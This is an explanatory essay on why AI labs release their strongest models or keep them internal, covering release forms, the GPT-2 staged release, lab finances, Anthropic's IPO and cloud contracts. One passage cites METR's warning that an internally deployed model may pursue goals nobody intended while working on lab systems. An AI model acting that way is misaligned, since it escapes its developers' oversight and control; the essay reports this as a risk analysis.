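# Why AI labs release their strongest models or keep them internal

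## Forms of release and what keeping a model internal means

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples, and most lists add Meta and xAI. Each model is a large file containing billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the lab's computers adjust during training until the model can write prose and software, answer questions and carry out long tasks. To use the model, someone has to load this file onto specialised chips and run it. Compute is the industry's term for the computing power that goes into training models, running experiments and serving customers.

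Consumers mostly use a model through an app such as ChatGPT. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's total at 1.2 billion weekly users. Companies also buy access for their staff, and earlier in 2026 business customers brought in more than 40% of OpenAI's revenue. Outside developers build their own software on top of a model through an application programming interface, or API. The developer's program sends text to the lab's servers, which run the model and send back the answer. The lab bills by volume, and the developer never receives the model file.

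### The range of choices

AI models can be released to different degrees. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the AI systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022 into six levels of release, from fully closed to fully open. More openness makes outside research and auditing easier but misuse harder to control.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, are at the open end of the range. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) distinguishes them from fully open models, whose developers also publish the training data and source code. In both cases the developer gives up control permanently, because it cannot take back copied files or stop users from removing the safety filters. The strongest models of 2026 are not open-weight. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated from its index of many benchmarks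 that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average since January.

General release means making a model available to any paying customer or member of the public, usually through an app or an API. The model itself stays on the lab's servers or those of a company it trusts, so the lab can log what users do, limit how many requests they make and cut them off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) calls this arrangement structured access. The lab cannot fully prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on the stronger model's answers.

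A lab can also sell a smaller or weakened version of a model and keep the original internal. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports one researcher's view that labs will probably train a large model, never release it, and distil it into cheaper models for customers. Customers would get some of the large model's benefits but couldn't query it directly.

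Under restricted access, the lab gives a model only to selected outside organisations, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. The restriction is more effective when the model stays on the lab's servers. Solaiman notes that organisations able to download the file can pass it on, and that nobody can fully check whether they have.

An even narrower form of release is a product that runs on a model outsiders cannot query directly. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) gives the example of a Google language model inside Google Search, which serves the public but shows users only what appears on the search page. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that some people now see a similar approach as a solution for much stronger models. Companies would keep frontier models internal and let outsiders benefit through products for business,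 science and mathematics.

Internal deployment means using a model inside the company that built it, for research, coding or other work. In the most closed arrangement, this is the model's only use, and nobody outside the company has access. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) includes the example of Meta, which used a system called TestGen-LLM only on the software of Instagram and Facebook. In the extreme case, outsiders do not know that the model exists.

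Keeping a model internal removes the danger from careless or malicious customers, but other dangers remain. The evaluation group METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that thieves can steal the model file, employees can misuse the model, and the model itself may pursue goals that nobody intended while it works on the lab's systems. Internal use also eventually affects the public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes it as "upstream" of external use, since a lab that improves its research with today's internal model shapes which models it can sell later, and when.

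### Why internal use does not rule out sale

A lab can use a model internally and sell access to it at the same time, because it can run copies on separate chips for its researchers and its customers. It pays for training only once, however many copies it runs. Stix and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost $40 million, while answering a single query cost a few cents.

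A lab can release a model and also use it internally, so researchers have had to change how they define internal deployment. Earlier definitions required that only the developer have access to the model. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) deliberately dropped that condition in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* They count any model that does sensitive work inside the lab, such as AI research or producing training data, because such a model may also be sold to outside customers.

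A lab that sells access to a model can still use it for its own research. So even if a model that can do AI research is worth far more to its maker than customers would ever pay, that is not a reason to keep it internal. Suppose a model is worth $3 billion a year to the lab's own research, and customers would pay $2 billion a year more than it costs to serve them. Keeping the model internal yields $3 billion a year, while using it internally and selling it yields $5 billion. If the research value rises tenfold, the two options yield $30 billion and $32 billion, so selling still adds $2 billion.

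A loss caused by the release itself can reverse this result. Release pays when the profit from sales, *S*, is greater than that loss, *L*. If rivals learn enough from the released model to cost the lab $2.5 billion, *L* exceeds *S*, and the lab earns $3 billion by keeping the model but only $2.5 billion by releasing it. *L* also includes any harm or blame the lab would bear if the model proved dangerous, and the legal cost of putting it on the market. Copying the model file costs almost nothing, but the chips that run it can do only one job at a time, so if customers take chips that researchers need, the lost research is also part of *L*. A high research value counts against release only if serving customers would take chips from researchers, or if rivals would use the model to speed up their own research.

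Stix and colleagues offer two reasons why labs may stop selling their best models. First, sales revenue could "quickly pale in comparison" to the value of automating the lab's own researchers. Second, in a race where the winner takes nearly everything, a lab would not want competitors to have its best tools. By the reasoning above, the second reason can justify exclusive use on its own, but the first can do so only if chips are scarce.

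Researchers in the field also seem to think that labs would keep models internal mostly because of what they would lose by releasing them. In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, mostly from frontier labs and universities, about models able to contribute meaningfully to frontier AI development. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release; the rest thought it would depend on the company or on government, or expected some mixture. The most common reason given for secrecy was the risk of helping competitors, which came up in 12 interviews, followed by limited compute in 10 and security or the spread of capabilities in 6. In 10 interviews, researchers argued that labs need revenue and investors too badly to hold anything back. The group was small (the team had invited 182 people),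 and the counts only record how often people raised each reason, so they are weak evidence of how strong the reasons are.

### Hoarding and delay

Hoarding means choosing to keep the strongest model internal after it is good enough to sell, for any reason, including greed or caution. Ordinary delay is not hoarding. A model comes out of training unfinished, and staff still have to test it, train it to refuse harmful requests, make it cheap enough to run and build the software around it. They usually start using it themselves before this work is done. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) makes the corresponding legal point that exclusive internal use can be temporary or last for a model's whole life.

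Most known cases look like delayed releases. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and reported spending that time on safety research, risk assessment and further improvement. Anthropic staff apparently used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 before customers could, and OpenAI staff did the same with GPT-5.5, according to Pistillo's reading of the documents the companies published with these models. An older case is harder to classify. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. It is unclear from the remark whether that model was ready to sell, or whether anyone then knew how well a chatbot would sell.

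The internal-external gap is how far a lab's best internal model is ahead of its best generally released one, measured in months or in capability. A gap can exist even when a lab releases every model as fast as it can. Suppose a lab finishes a stronger model every four months and needs three months to prepare each for sale. For three months out of every four, its staff will have a better model than customers can buy. A gap suggests hoarding when it grows much longer than preparation takes, or when preparation stops and the lab still does not release the model.

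That caution applies to the reports of late 2026. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. They also said that the companies were struggling to make these models safe enough to release, and that people inside and outside the companies were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. A lab that holds a model back while trying to make it safe is delaying its release, as long as it intends to finish that work. Reserving models for internal use because they are dangerous would be hoarding, and would bring the labs closer to the scenario in AI 2027, a 2025 forecast in which the leading lab keeps its best models to itself.

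### GPT-2, released in stages

The difference between withholding a model and delaying its release was already unclear in 2019. That February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), but declined to release it. Its staff worried that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, impersonations and spam. OpenAI published a much smaller version with 117 million parameters and called the decision an experiment it was not sure was right.

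In May 2019, OpenAI adopted a plan to release GPT-2 in stages. It released a version with 345 million parameters and gave the two larger ones to partners in AI and security research. It released the next larger version in August and the full model in November. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), the purpose was to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society get used to such models.

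During the staged release of GPT-2, OpenAI's partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's texts on a ten-point scale. The full model scored 6.91, the next size down 6.72 and the one below that 6.07. OpenAI treated the small difference between the two largest models as a reason to release the full one, and reported no strong evidence of misuse up to that point. It is unclear whether the staged release prevented harm or there was little harm to prevent, because no one had published the full model in February for comparison.

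GPT-2 also shows how much the choice to release a model depends on what a lab can offer. At the time, release meant handing over the weights, which can't be undone. For GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, OpenAI opened an API instead, which let it sell use of the model while keeping the weights.

### When the best choice depends on someone else

One factor in OpenAI's May decision was how likely others were to build and publish a similar model, and how soon, since withholding a model achieves little if others are about to publish one anyway. OpenAI judged that many groups could already train a model like its 345-million-parameter version. The worry was reasonable, because according to OpenAI, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI revealed a comparable model, GROVER, soon afterwards, though they too withheld the large versions.

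Two bakeries on one street are each deciding whether to open on Sundays. The table gives their weekly profits in dollars, with bakery A's first.

| | B opens | B stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| **A opens** | 800, 800 | 1,300, 700 |
| **A stays closed** | 700, 1,300 | 1,000, 1,000 |

A best response is the choice that pays a player most, given what the others choose. If B opens, A's best response is to open, which earns A 800 instead of 700. If B stays closed, A's best response is still to open, which earns 1,300 instead of 1,000. Opening is therefore a dominant choice for A, meaning that it pays more whatever B does. The same is true for B. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which each player's choice is a best response to the others', and the only equilibrium here is for both to open. Both bakers would earn more if both stayed closed, but a baker who closes alone loses customers to the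 other.

Opening would no longer be dominant if Sunday trade were so thin that two open bakeries would earn only 600 each. A would then do better to stay closed and take 700 if B opened, but should still open if B stayed closed. There would be two equilibria of this kind, each with one bakery open and the other closed, and A's best choice would depend on what it expected B to do. For a lab, release is dominant if *S* exceeds *L* whatever its rivals decide. If their decisions change the size of either, the lab may have no dominant choice.

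## Revenue and investment that depend on release

Most frontier labs need the profit from sales, *S*, to build their next model. They also need investors, who look at sales before investing more. Unless a lab has another source of money, keeping a model internal loses it sales and also makes its next model harder to fund.

### How one release pays for the next

The steps are easiest to follow at Anthropic, which published its accounts in October 2026 as it prepared to sell shares to the public. The accounts were in its Form S-1, the prospectus US companies must file before such a sale. In November, Anthropic added its third-quarter results.

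Customers start using a model after its release, and most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much they use. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, about 80% of it from businesses that paid by usage. A better model can increase what existing customers spend, because they give it more work. In June, the investment-data firm PitchBook (2026) conservatively estimated that Anthropic's existing customers were increasing their spending by 40% a year.

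The revenue pays for compute. Running models for customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in those six months, leaving nearly $14 billion of its revenue. The company spent $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure to develop future models. Fast-growing sales also attract investors. Anthropic had raised a total of $141 billion, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. With that money and the prospect of further sales, the company can order compute years in advance, then train and release a stronger model.

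Anthropic has to commit to buying compute long before it earns the revenue to pay for it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported revenue of $17 billion for the quarter and about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure and much of it owed to cloud companies. That total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in further compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). At $17 billion a quarter, Anthropic would need about thirteen years of revenue to cover the $895 billion. The money is not all due at once, and some of the contracts last as long as 20 years, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

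Anthropic's customers have made much weaker commitments. Many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, and Kahn reports that in June the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, and warned them that it expected growth to slow.

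A lab that holds back its next model keeps this revenue at first, because customers go on using the current one, but it loses more of it as rivals release better models and customers switch. Results from the third quarter of 2026 suggest that this can happen within months. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell to 47%, from about 144% the quarter before. Mowshowitz thinks this was because its models compared poorly with rivals' for a time, though he also mentions claims that customers use less AI in summer. OpenAI's revenue grew nearly 50% over the same three months, to $10 billion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credits competitive new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on AI agents.

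These figures don't show how much of the gain came from OpenAI's better models and how much from its lower prices. The gain may also have been short-lived. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections. If the effect of a release fades that quickly, a lab that needs its revenue to keep growing has to keep releasing models.

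### Why a held model loses sale value

Suppose a lab finishes a model in January that no competitor can match, but waits until July to sell it. During those six months, other companies find cheaper ways to do the same work. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that cost $100 in January would cost about $53 in April and $28 in July.

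The lab also misses six months of sales. Suppose it would sell $1 billion of access in January, the volume of work stays the same, and the price falls by about 19% a month, following Epoch AI's estimate. Releasing the model in January would bring in $4.8 billion by the end of the year, while waiting until July would bring in $1.0 billion, or 78% less. At a constant price, the lab would lose only half, because it would sell the model for six months instead of twelve.

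This example significantly overstates the loss, because part of the $4.8 billion would have come from customers who were already paying for the lab's previous model. If they keep buying the older model during the wait, the lab loses only the extra they would have paid for the new one.

The 13-fold figure is also only a rough guide to what customers will pay, because it tracks the cost of a fixed level of ability, and many customers will pay extra for the best model available. According to Nolan, price cuts that came with new models, together with contractual discounts, reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or about 5% of its second-quarter revenue. Epoch AI's rate would imply a fall of nearly half in three months. Anthropic avoided most of that fall, probably because it kept replacing its models and so wasn't selling the same level of ability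 each quarter. A lab that keeps a finished model internal can't avoid the fall in this way, because the model stays the same while competing models improve.

The value the model loses therefore depends mostly on the lab's lead. If rivals need a year to match it, the lab can still charge close to the original price in July and loses little beyond the six months of sales. If they need two months, the lab will be selling an ordinary model by then. Open-weight models also limit what the lab can charge. They usually lag by about four months, so by July customers might be able to download something about as good and pay only for the chips to run it. The lag could be longer for a model that nobody outside the lab has been able to copy.

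Two other things reduce the loss. Running the model costs the lab less as engineers improve the software, so its profit on each task can shrink more slowly than the price. A cheap model that matches an expensive one on a benchmark may also do worse on long or unusual work, and for that work a company may prefer to pay for the expensive model rather than check every result from the cheap one.

### What release brings besides money

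When people use a model through an app or an API, the lab can find out where it fails. The lab's own staff mostly use it for research and software, so they may never notice its mistakes in tax returns or Portuguese contracts. Customers who keep using an older model still provide useful information about what people want, but they can't reveal mistakes that only the new model makes.

Collecting this information can reduce sales, because business customers may not want a lab to keep their documents. Mowshowitz lists "data retention issues" with Fable, one of Anthropic's models, among the causes of the company's weak quarter. As a compromise, a lab can restrict access to partners who agree to report problems, but it then learns about a narrower range of work.

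An early release also gives developers time to adapt their work to a model. They write instructions that suit it, connect it to their company's software and test the results, and they have to repeat some of this work if they change supplier. A lab that releases six months after a rival has to persuade customers that its model is enough of an improvement to justify switching.

Customers seem to be able to switch labs fairly easily. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, called the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models "existential" and said that some open models were as good without the price tag. That is one executive's opinion, but Anthropic also acts as if customers could leave easily. It has offered discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend and no right to cancel, which it would not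 need to do if habit were enough to keep them. PitchBook's estimate of 40% growth in existing customers' spending is consistent with this, because almost everyone is buying more AI, and customers can spend more with one lab and still find it easy to switch.

The effect on recruitment is harder to measure. Researchers deciding where to work can try a released model, but must rely on the lab's description of an internal one. Staff who receive part of their pay in shares also benefit when sales raise the company's value. Some researchers leave for other reasons. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months, some of them arguing that it had pushed the industry closer to using AI to build ever more capable AI. Keeping models internal would not answer that objection, since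 the company could still use them to build more capable AI.

Sales give investors evidence of a lab's progress that is harder to fake than claims about an unreleased model, which outsiders have little means of checking. OpenAI shared its third-quarter figures with investors on a call on November 10, while it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* linked the rebound in revenue to demand for the company's newer models and business products. Without a general release, a lab can still show investors that a model is capable through benchmark scores, a mathematical proof or reports from a few outside partners, but these don't show how much customers will pay for it.

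### Labs that can afford to wait

The three leading developers depend on AI sales to very different degrees. The table gives their results for the third quarter of 2026, using figures for Alphabet, Google's parent company, in place of Google DeepMind's.

| | Revenue | Compared with a year earlier | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | $17.0 billion | 12 times as much | $0.6 billion loss |
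| **OpenAI** | $10.0 billion | 2.6 times as much | $10.9 billion loss |
| **Alphabet** | $127.6 billion | 1.25 times as much | $40.6 billion profit |

The gap in revenue between Anthropic and OpenAI is partly a matter of accounting. Anthropic includes sales made by its cloud partners, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of the sales in some of these channels, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026), a Chinese news report based on American coverage. The gap in losses is larger than it looks, because OpenAI's $10.9 billion loss appears to be an adjusted figure, and Anthropic's adjusted figure, which leaves out share-based pay and some charitable charges, is a profit of 15% of revenue.

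OpenAI would find it hardest to stop releasing its best models, because it loses more than a dollar for every dollar it takes in and investors have to make up the difference. If it kept those models internal, it would have to ask investors for more money while showing them weaker sales.

Anthropic could wait much longer. Mowshowitz estimated that it still had $131 billion of the money it had raised, and that it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. Its third-quarter operating expenses were $17.5 billion, including about $2 billion in non-cash charges. At that rate, the $131 billion would last about two years even if every customer stopped paying, and holding back one model would cost far less than losing every customer. If sales and expenses stayed at their third-quarter levels, Anthropic would lose about $0.6 billion a quarter, which it could cover for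 decades.

The commitments make a long wait expensive. The $131 billion would cover only about 15% of them, and Anthropic has to get most of the rest from sales or from investors who expect future sales. It can afford to hold back a model for some months, but it can't give up growth for years unless it finds a buyer for the compute or renegotiates its contracts.

Alphabet's profit comes largely from businesses older than its chatbots, so it could do without the income from a Gemini model more easily than other labs could. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reported that the company had commitments of $1.08 trillion, equal to about two years of its revenue, compared with thirteen years for Anthropic. But even Alphabet no longer pays for its expansion entirely from its own income. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reported that it invested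 $51.4 billion in the quarter, mostly to compete for AI compute, and spent $9.1 billion more than its operations brought in. In June, it had raised $84.8 billion by selling shares.

Alphabet also has more to protect. Its search business grew 12% in the third quarter, down from 17% in the second, and investors fear that people will ask chatbots instead. If Google kept Gemini internal, some of those people would use a competitor's chatbot. Its cloud business, where revenue doubled to $30.7 billion, also benefits from strong models to sell. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reported that traffic through Google's API had risen 40% in three months. A rich company can more easily survive without revenue from a new model, but it may lose more if existing customers leave.

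Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling anything. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded the lab in 2024, and the company said its first product would be a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. Investors had no sales to judge it by, so they had to rely on the founders' reputation and on what they expected such a system to be worth.

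Investors probably would not support a leading lab in the same way. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, so $3 billion would have covered about seven weeks of its compute. Investors can put a few billion dollars into a small team as a long shot, but hundreds of billions have to come from a much wider group, many of whom will want to see customers. They might change their minds if a lab could show that its internal model was close to automating research or much of the economy, because a few months of sales would then look small beside the expected return.

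### Whether a stock-market listing makes waiting more expensive

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Its initial public offering, the first sale of its shares to the public, raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares closed at just over $97 on their first day.

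Listed companies publish results every quarter, and investors can react to a disappointment within minutes. Alphabet's shares fell more than 11% after it published its third-quarter results, reducing its market value by over $280 billion. Its search business had grown 12%, when analysts expected 15%, though investors were also worried about its spending. If a listed lab's growth slowed because it kept a model internal, its shares could fall in the same way. Staff paid partly in shares would lose some of the value of their pay, and the lab would have to sell more shares to raise the same amount of money.

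Anthropic's managers have unusual protection from this pressure. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. A separate trust, whose members are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally has the power to elect a majority of the directors. Ordinary shareholders therefore can't replace the managers for holding a model back or stop them from releasing one too early. Mowshowitz doubts that the trust would stop an early release, since he regards it as a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

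In September, Anthropic's chief executive warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom in AI safety. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. But on November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened.

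The rise is hard to interpret. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption, and some investors may have taken them as a sign that it had a very strong internal model. If so, the unreleased model raised the share price without earning anything from customers. Investors may also have thought that a short delay would do the business little harm and make a damaging accident less likely. The company was still selling its existing models, so a loss of customers would not appear in its accounts for months. The reaction is evidence that investors will tolerate a brief, explained pause, but little evidence of how they would treat a lab that kept its best models internal for a year.

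The money from Anthropic's listing may make it easier for the company to delay a release, because shareholders can't ask for it back. Existing owners sold some of the shares, so Anthropic did not receive the full $81.3 billion, but it now has more cash to draw on if sales slow. OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027 and does not have to publish quarterly accounts, but it has to persuade private investors to cover losses of more than $10 billion a quarter, and they can refuse to take part in the next round. For now, OpenAI's need for new money probably puts more pressure on it to release than Anthropic's listing puts on Anthropic.

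## Contracts with cloud companies

Some investors in Anthropic and OpenAI are cloud companies that also supply the labs with computing power and help sell their models. Cloud companies own data centres and rent computing power to other businesses. The three largest are Amazon (Amazon Web Services, or AWS), Microsoft (Azure) and Google (Google Cloud). They also run cloud marketplaces, where customers buy access to other firms' models.

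Cloud companies have invested so much in AI labs that one might want to make a lab release its best model. Whether it could do so depends on the wording of their contracts, much of which is secret.

### Four kinds of term

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a competition regulator, ordered five companies to hand over information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) sets out the typical terms. The cloud companies received shares in the labs and rights to part of the labs' revenue, and the labs had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. The cloud companies also gained access to some of the labs' intellectual property, such as models and research methods. In some deals they had exclusive rights, board seats or a right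 to be consulted. The companies supplied this information by September 2024 and have since rewritten or added to many of the contracts.

Four kinds of term could affect whether a lab releases a model.

| Term | What it means for the lab | Push towards release |
|---|---|---|
| **Duty to supply models** | It must give the cloud company models to sell | Strong, but only for the models it covers |
| **Duty to spend** | It must pay for a minimum amount of compute | Weak and indirect |
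| **Funding tied to revenue** | It must reach a sales target to receive the money | Some if sales are close to the target, otherwise none |
| **Partner's right of use** | It must share models or research with the cloud company | Weak, and sometimes in the opposite direction |

Among the terms of a cloud contract, only a duty to supply directly requires a lab to hand over models, and small differences in wording can change which ones. If the duty covers every model the lab makes generally available, the lab must put each released model on the partner's marketplace but can keep others internal. If it covers every model the lab trains, keeping one internal would be a breach.

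Even then, the lab could break the contract and pay the penalty. It would be better off financially releasing the model if the profit from sales, *S*, plus the penalty for withholding it were greater than the loss from release, *L*. If *S* is $2 billion and *L* is $2.5 billion, a penalty of $300 million would not change the lab's choice, but a penalty of $1 billion would.

FTC staff describe marketplace sales and the use of models in the cloud companies' products as "opportunities" for both sides, which sounds weaker than an obligation. The staff asked the companies how the partnerships affected decisions about new product releases, but their summary of findings mentions no right for a cloud company to order a release. The summary combines three partnerships and leaves out confidential details, so an individual contract could still be stricter.

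### Anthropic's duty to spend

Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion on AWS from May 2026 to April 2036, $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by June 2033, according to the amended prospectus cited in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Spread evenly over the contracts, these minimums come to about $34 billion a year, or half of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

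Anthropic owes this money even if it uses less compute than it expected. If it spends less than the minimum with Amazon or Google, it generally has to pay the difference, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). It can end each of the three agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. It can also cancel any part of the Microsoft agreement if Microsoft hasn't delivered the capacity for that part.

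Anthropic could use the compute for its own research, since a minimum payment doesn't oblige it to sell anything. It owes the same amount whether or not it releases its next model. Suppose a lab owes $10 billion a year for compute. Its older models would bring in $12 billion after other costs, and releasing a new one would raise that to $15 billion. After paying for compute, the lab has $2 billion if it keeps the new model internal and $5 billion if it releases it. Releasing the model is worth $3 billion, the same as if the lab had no commitment.

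The commitment starts to matter when the lab can't pay. If the older models brought in only $8 billion, the lab would have to find another $2 billion from savings or investors, and a long delay could bankrupt it. Anthropic is not close to that point. Its commitments due in the twelve months after September 2026 came to $69.8 billion, a little over half of the cash and short-term investments it held even before it sold shares to the public.

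Anthropic could also leave some of its other contracts if sales fell. It agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, the AI division of the rocket company SpaceX, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity. From early 2027, either side can cancel the contract with 90 days' notice.

OpenAI's position is harder to judge because it has published no comparable filing. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) lists $730.4 billion of compute contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic. AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's total as non-cancellable, but could find no cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's. If OpenAI can cancel much of its compute, it could afford a longer delay than the size of its contracts suggests.

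The chip company Broadcom, which leases equipment to Anthropic, has made it easier for Anthropic to wait before releasing a model by agreeing to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, instead of cash rent. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Broadcom normally charges 9% a year and adds the interest to the debt every quarter. At that rate, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years. The notes let Anthropic keep the chips without paying for them out of current sales, but increase what it must eventually repay.

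### Funding tied to revenue targets

Google and Amazon have also promised Anthropic more money if it meets certain conditions. Rijo says Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, though that figure seems to include about $10 billion that Google has already paid for shares. According to Zinner, Anthropic can request up to $20 billion more until December 2030, and Google can defer some of it if Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months is too low. Google also had an option to buy shares alongside the public offering, which could reduce the $20 billion to $10 billion.

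A revenue target affects a lab's decision to release a model only if the release would make the difference between meeting and missing the target. Suppose a cloud company will provide $5 billion if a lab's annual revenue reaches $60 billion. If the lab expects $58 billion without a new model and $62 billion with it, releasing the model adds $4 billion in sales and secures the $5 billion. If the lab expects $70 billion without the new model, the target gives it no reason to release.

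If the lab missed the target, it would lose less than the full $5 billion, because it would have had to give the cloud company shares or debt in return for the money. If other investors would supply the same amount on terms that cost the lab $200 million more, missing the target would cost it $200 million.

Anthropic has historically exceeded Google's targets, and it had not drawn any of the $20 billion by the end of June. Its revenue has grown so fast that a delay of a few months probably wouldn't make it miss a target. The targets could rise steeply before 2030, but the public can't check because Anthropic blacked them out.

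Anthropic also blacked out chip prices, several of the prices at which the financing converts into shares, and the amounts of computing capacity that Amazon's funding depends on. US rules let a company omit contract details that it treats as confidential and that are not material (important to investors). If Anthropic applied the rule properly, it does not think investors need to know the exact targets, which is weak evidence that the targets put little pressure on the company.

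Amazon will provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. These conditions do not depend on sales, so a lab could meet them even if it used all the new capacity for research.

### Sales through cloud marketplaces

EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that cloud marketplaces supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. That share came to about $7.8 billion. A business that already uses AWS can add Claude to its existing account instead of signing a contract with a new supplier.

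The 48% figure measures how much Anthropic depends on marketplaces, not what it has promised them. If Anthropic kept its next model internal, the marketplaces could keep selling its older models until customers moved to competing models on the same platforms. In April 2026, OpenAI gained the right to offer all its products on any cloud, so an AWS customer disappointed with Claude may soon be able to switch to OpenAI's models without leaving AWS.

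This competition gives cloud companies some influence over labs, even when the labs have no duty to supply them. In Foley's *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (2026), the analyst David Berry argued that Microsoft can now pick the best models to offer, while OpenAI has to be the best to attract cloud companies. A marketplace could promote whichever lab supplies its newest model first. But a lab whose model no rival can match also has influence, because customers may choose a cloud company that offers it.

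### From exclusivity to "first on Azure"

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider four years later, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). The companies dropped that exclusivity in January 2025, but OpenAI still had to sell its API only through Azure. The companies published no requirement that OpenAI put every model in the API.

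The agreement also contained an unusual exception for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI could then have kept its most valuable models from Microsoft, its largest partner.

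That made the definition worth a great deal of money. A 2023 agreement reportedly treated AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit for its earliest investors. Taken literally, the test was about what the systems could earn, so a model that OpenAI had never sold might have passed. In practice, unless OpenAI sold the model, it would have had difficulty convincing Microsoft that the model could earn that much.

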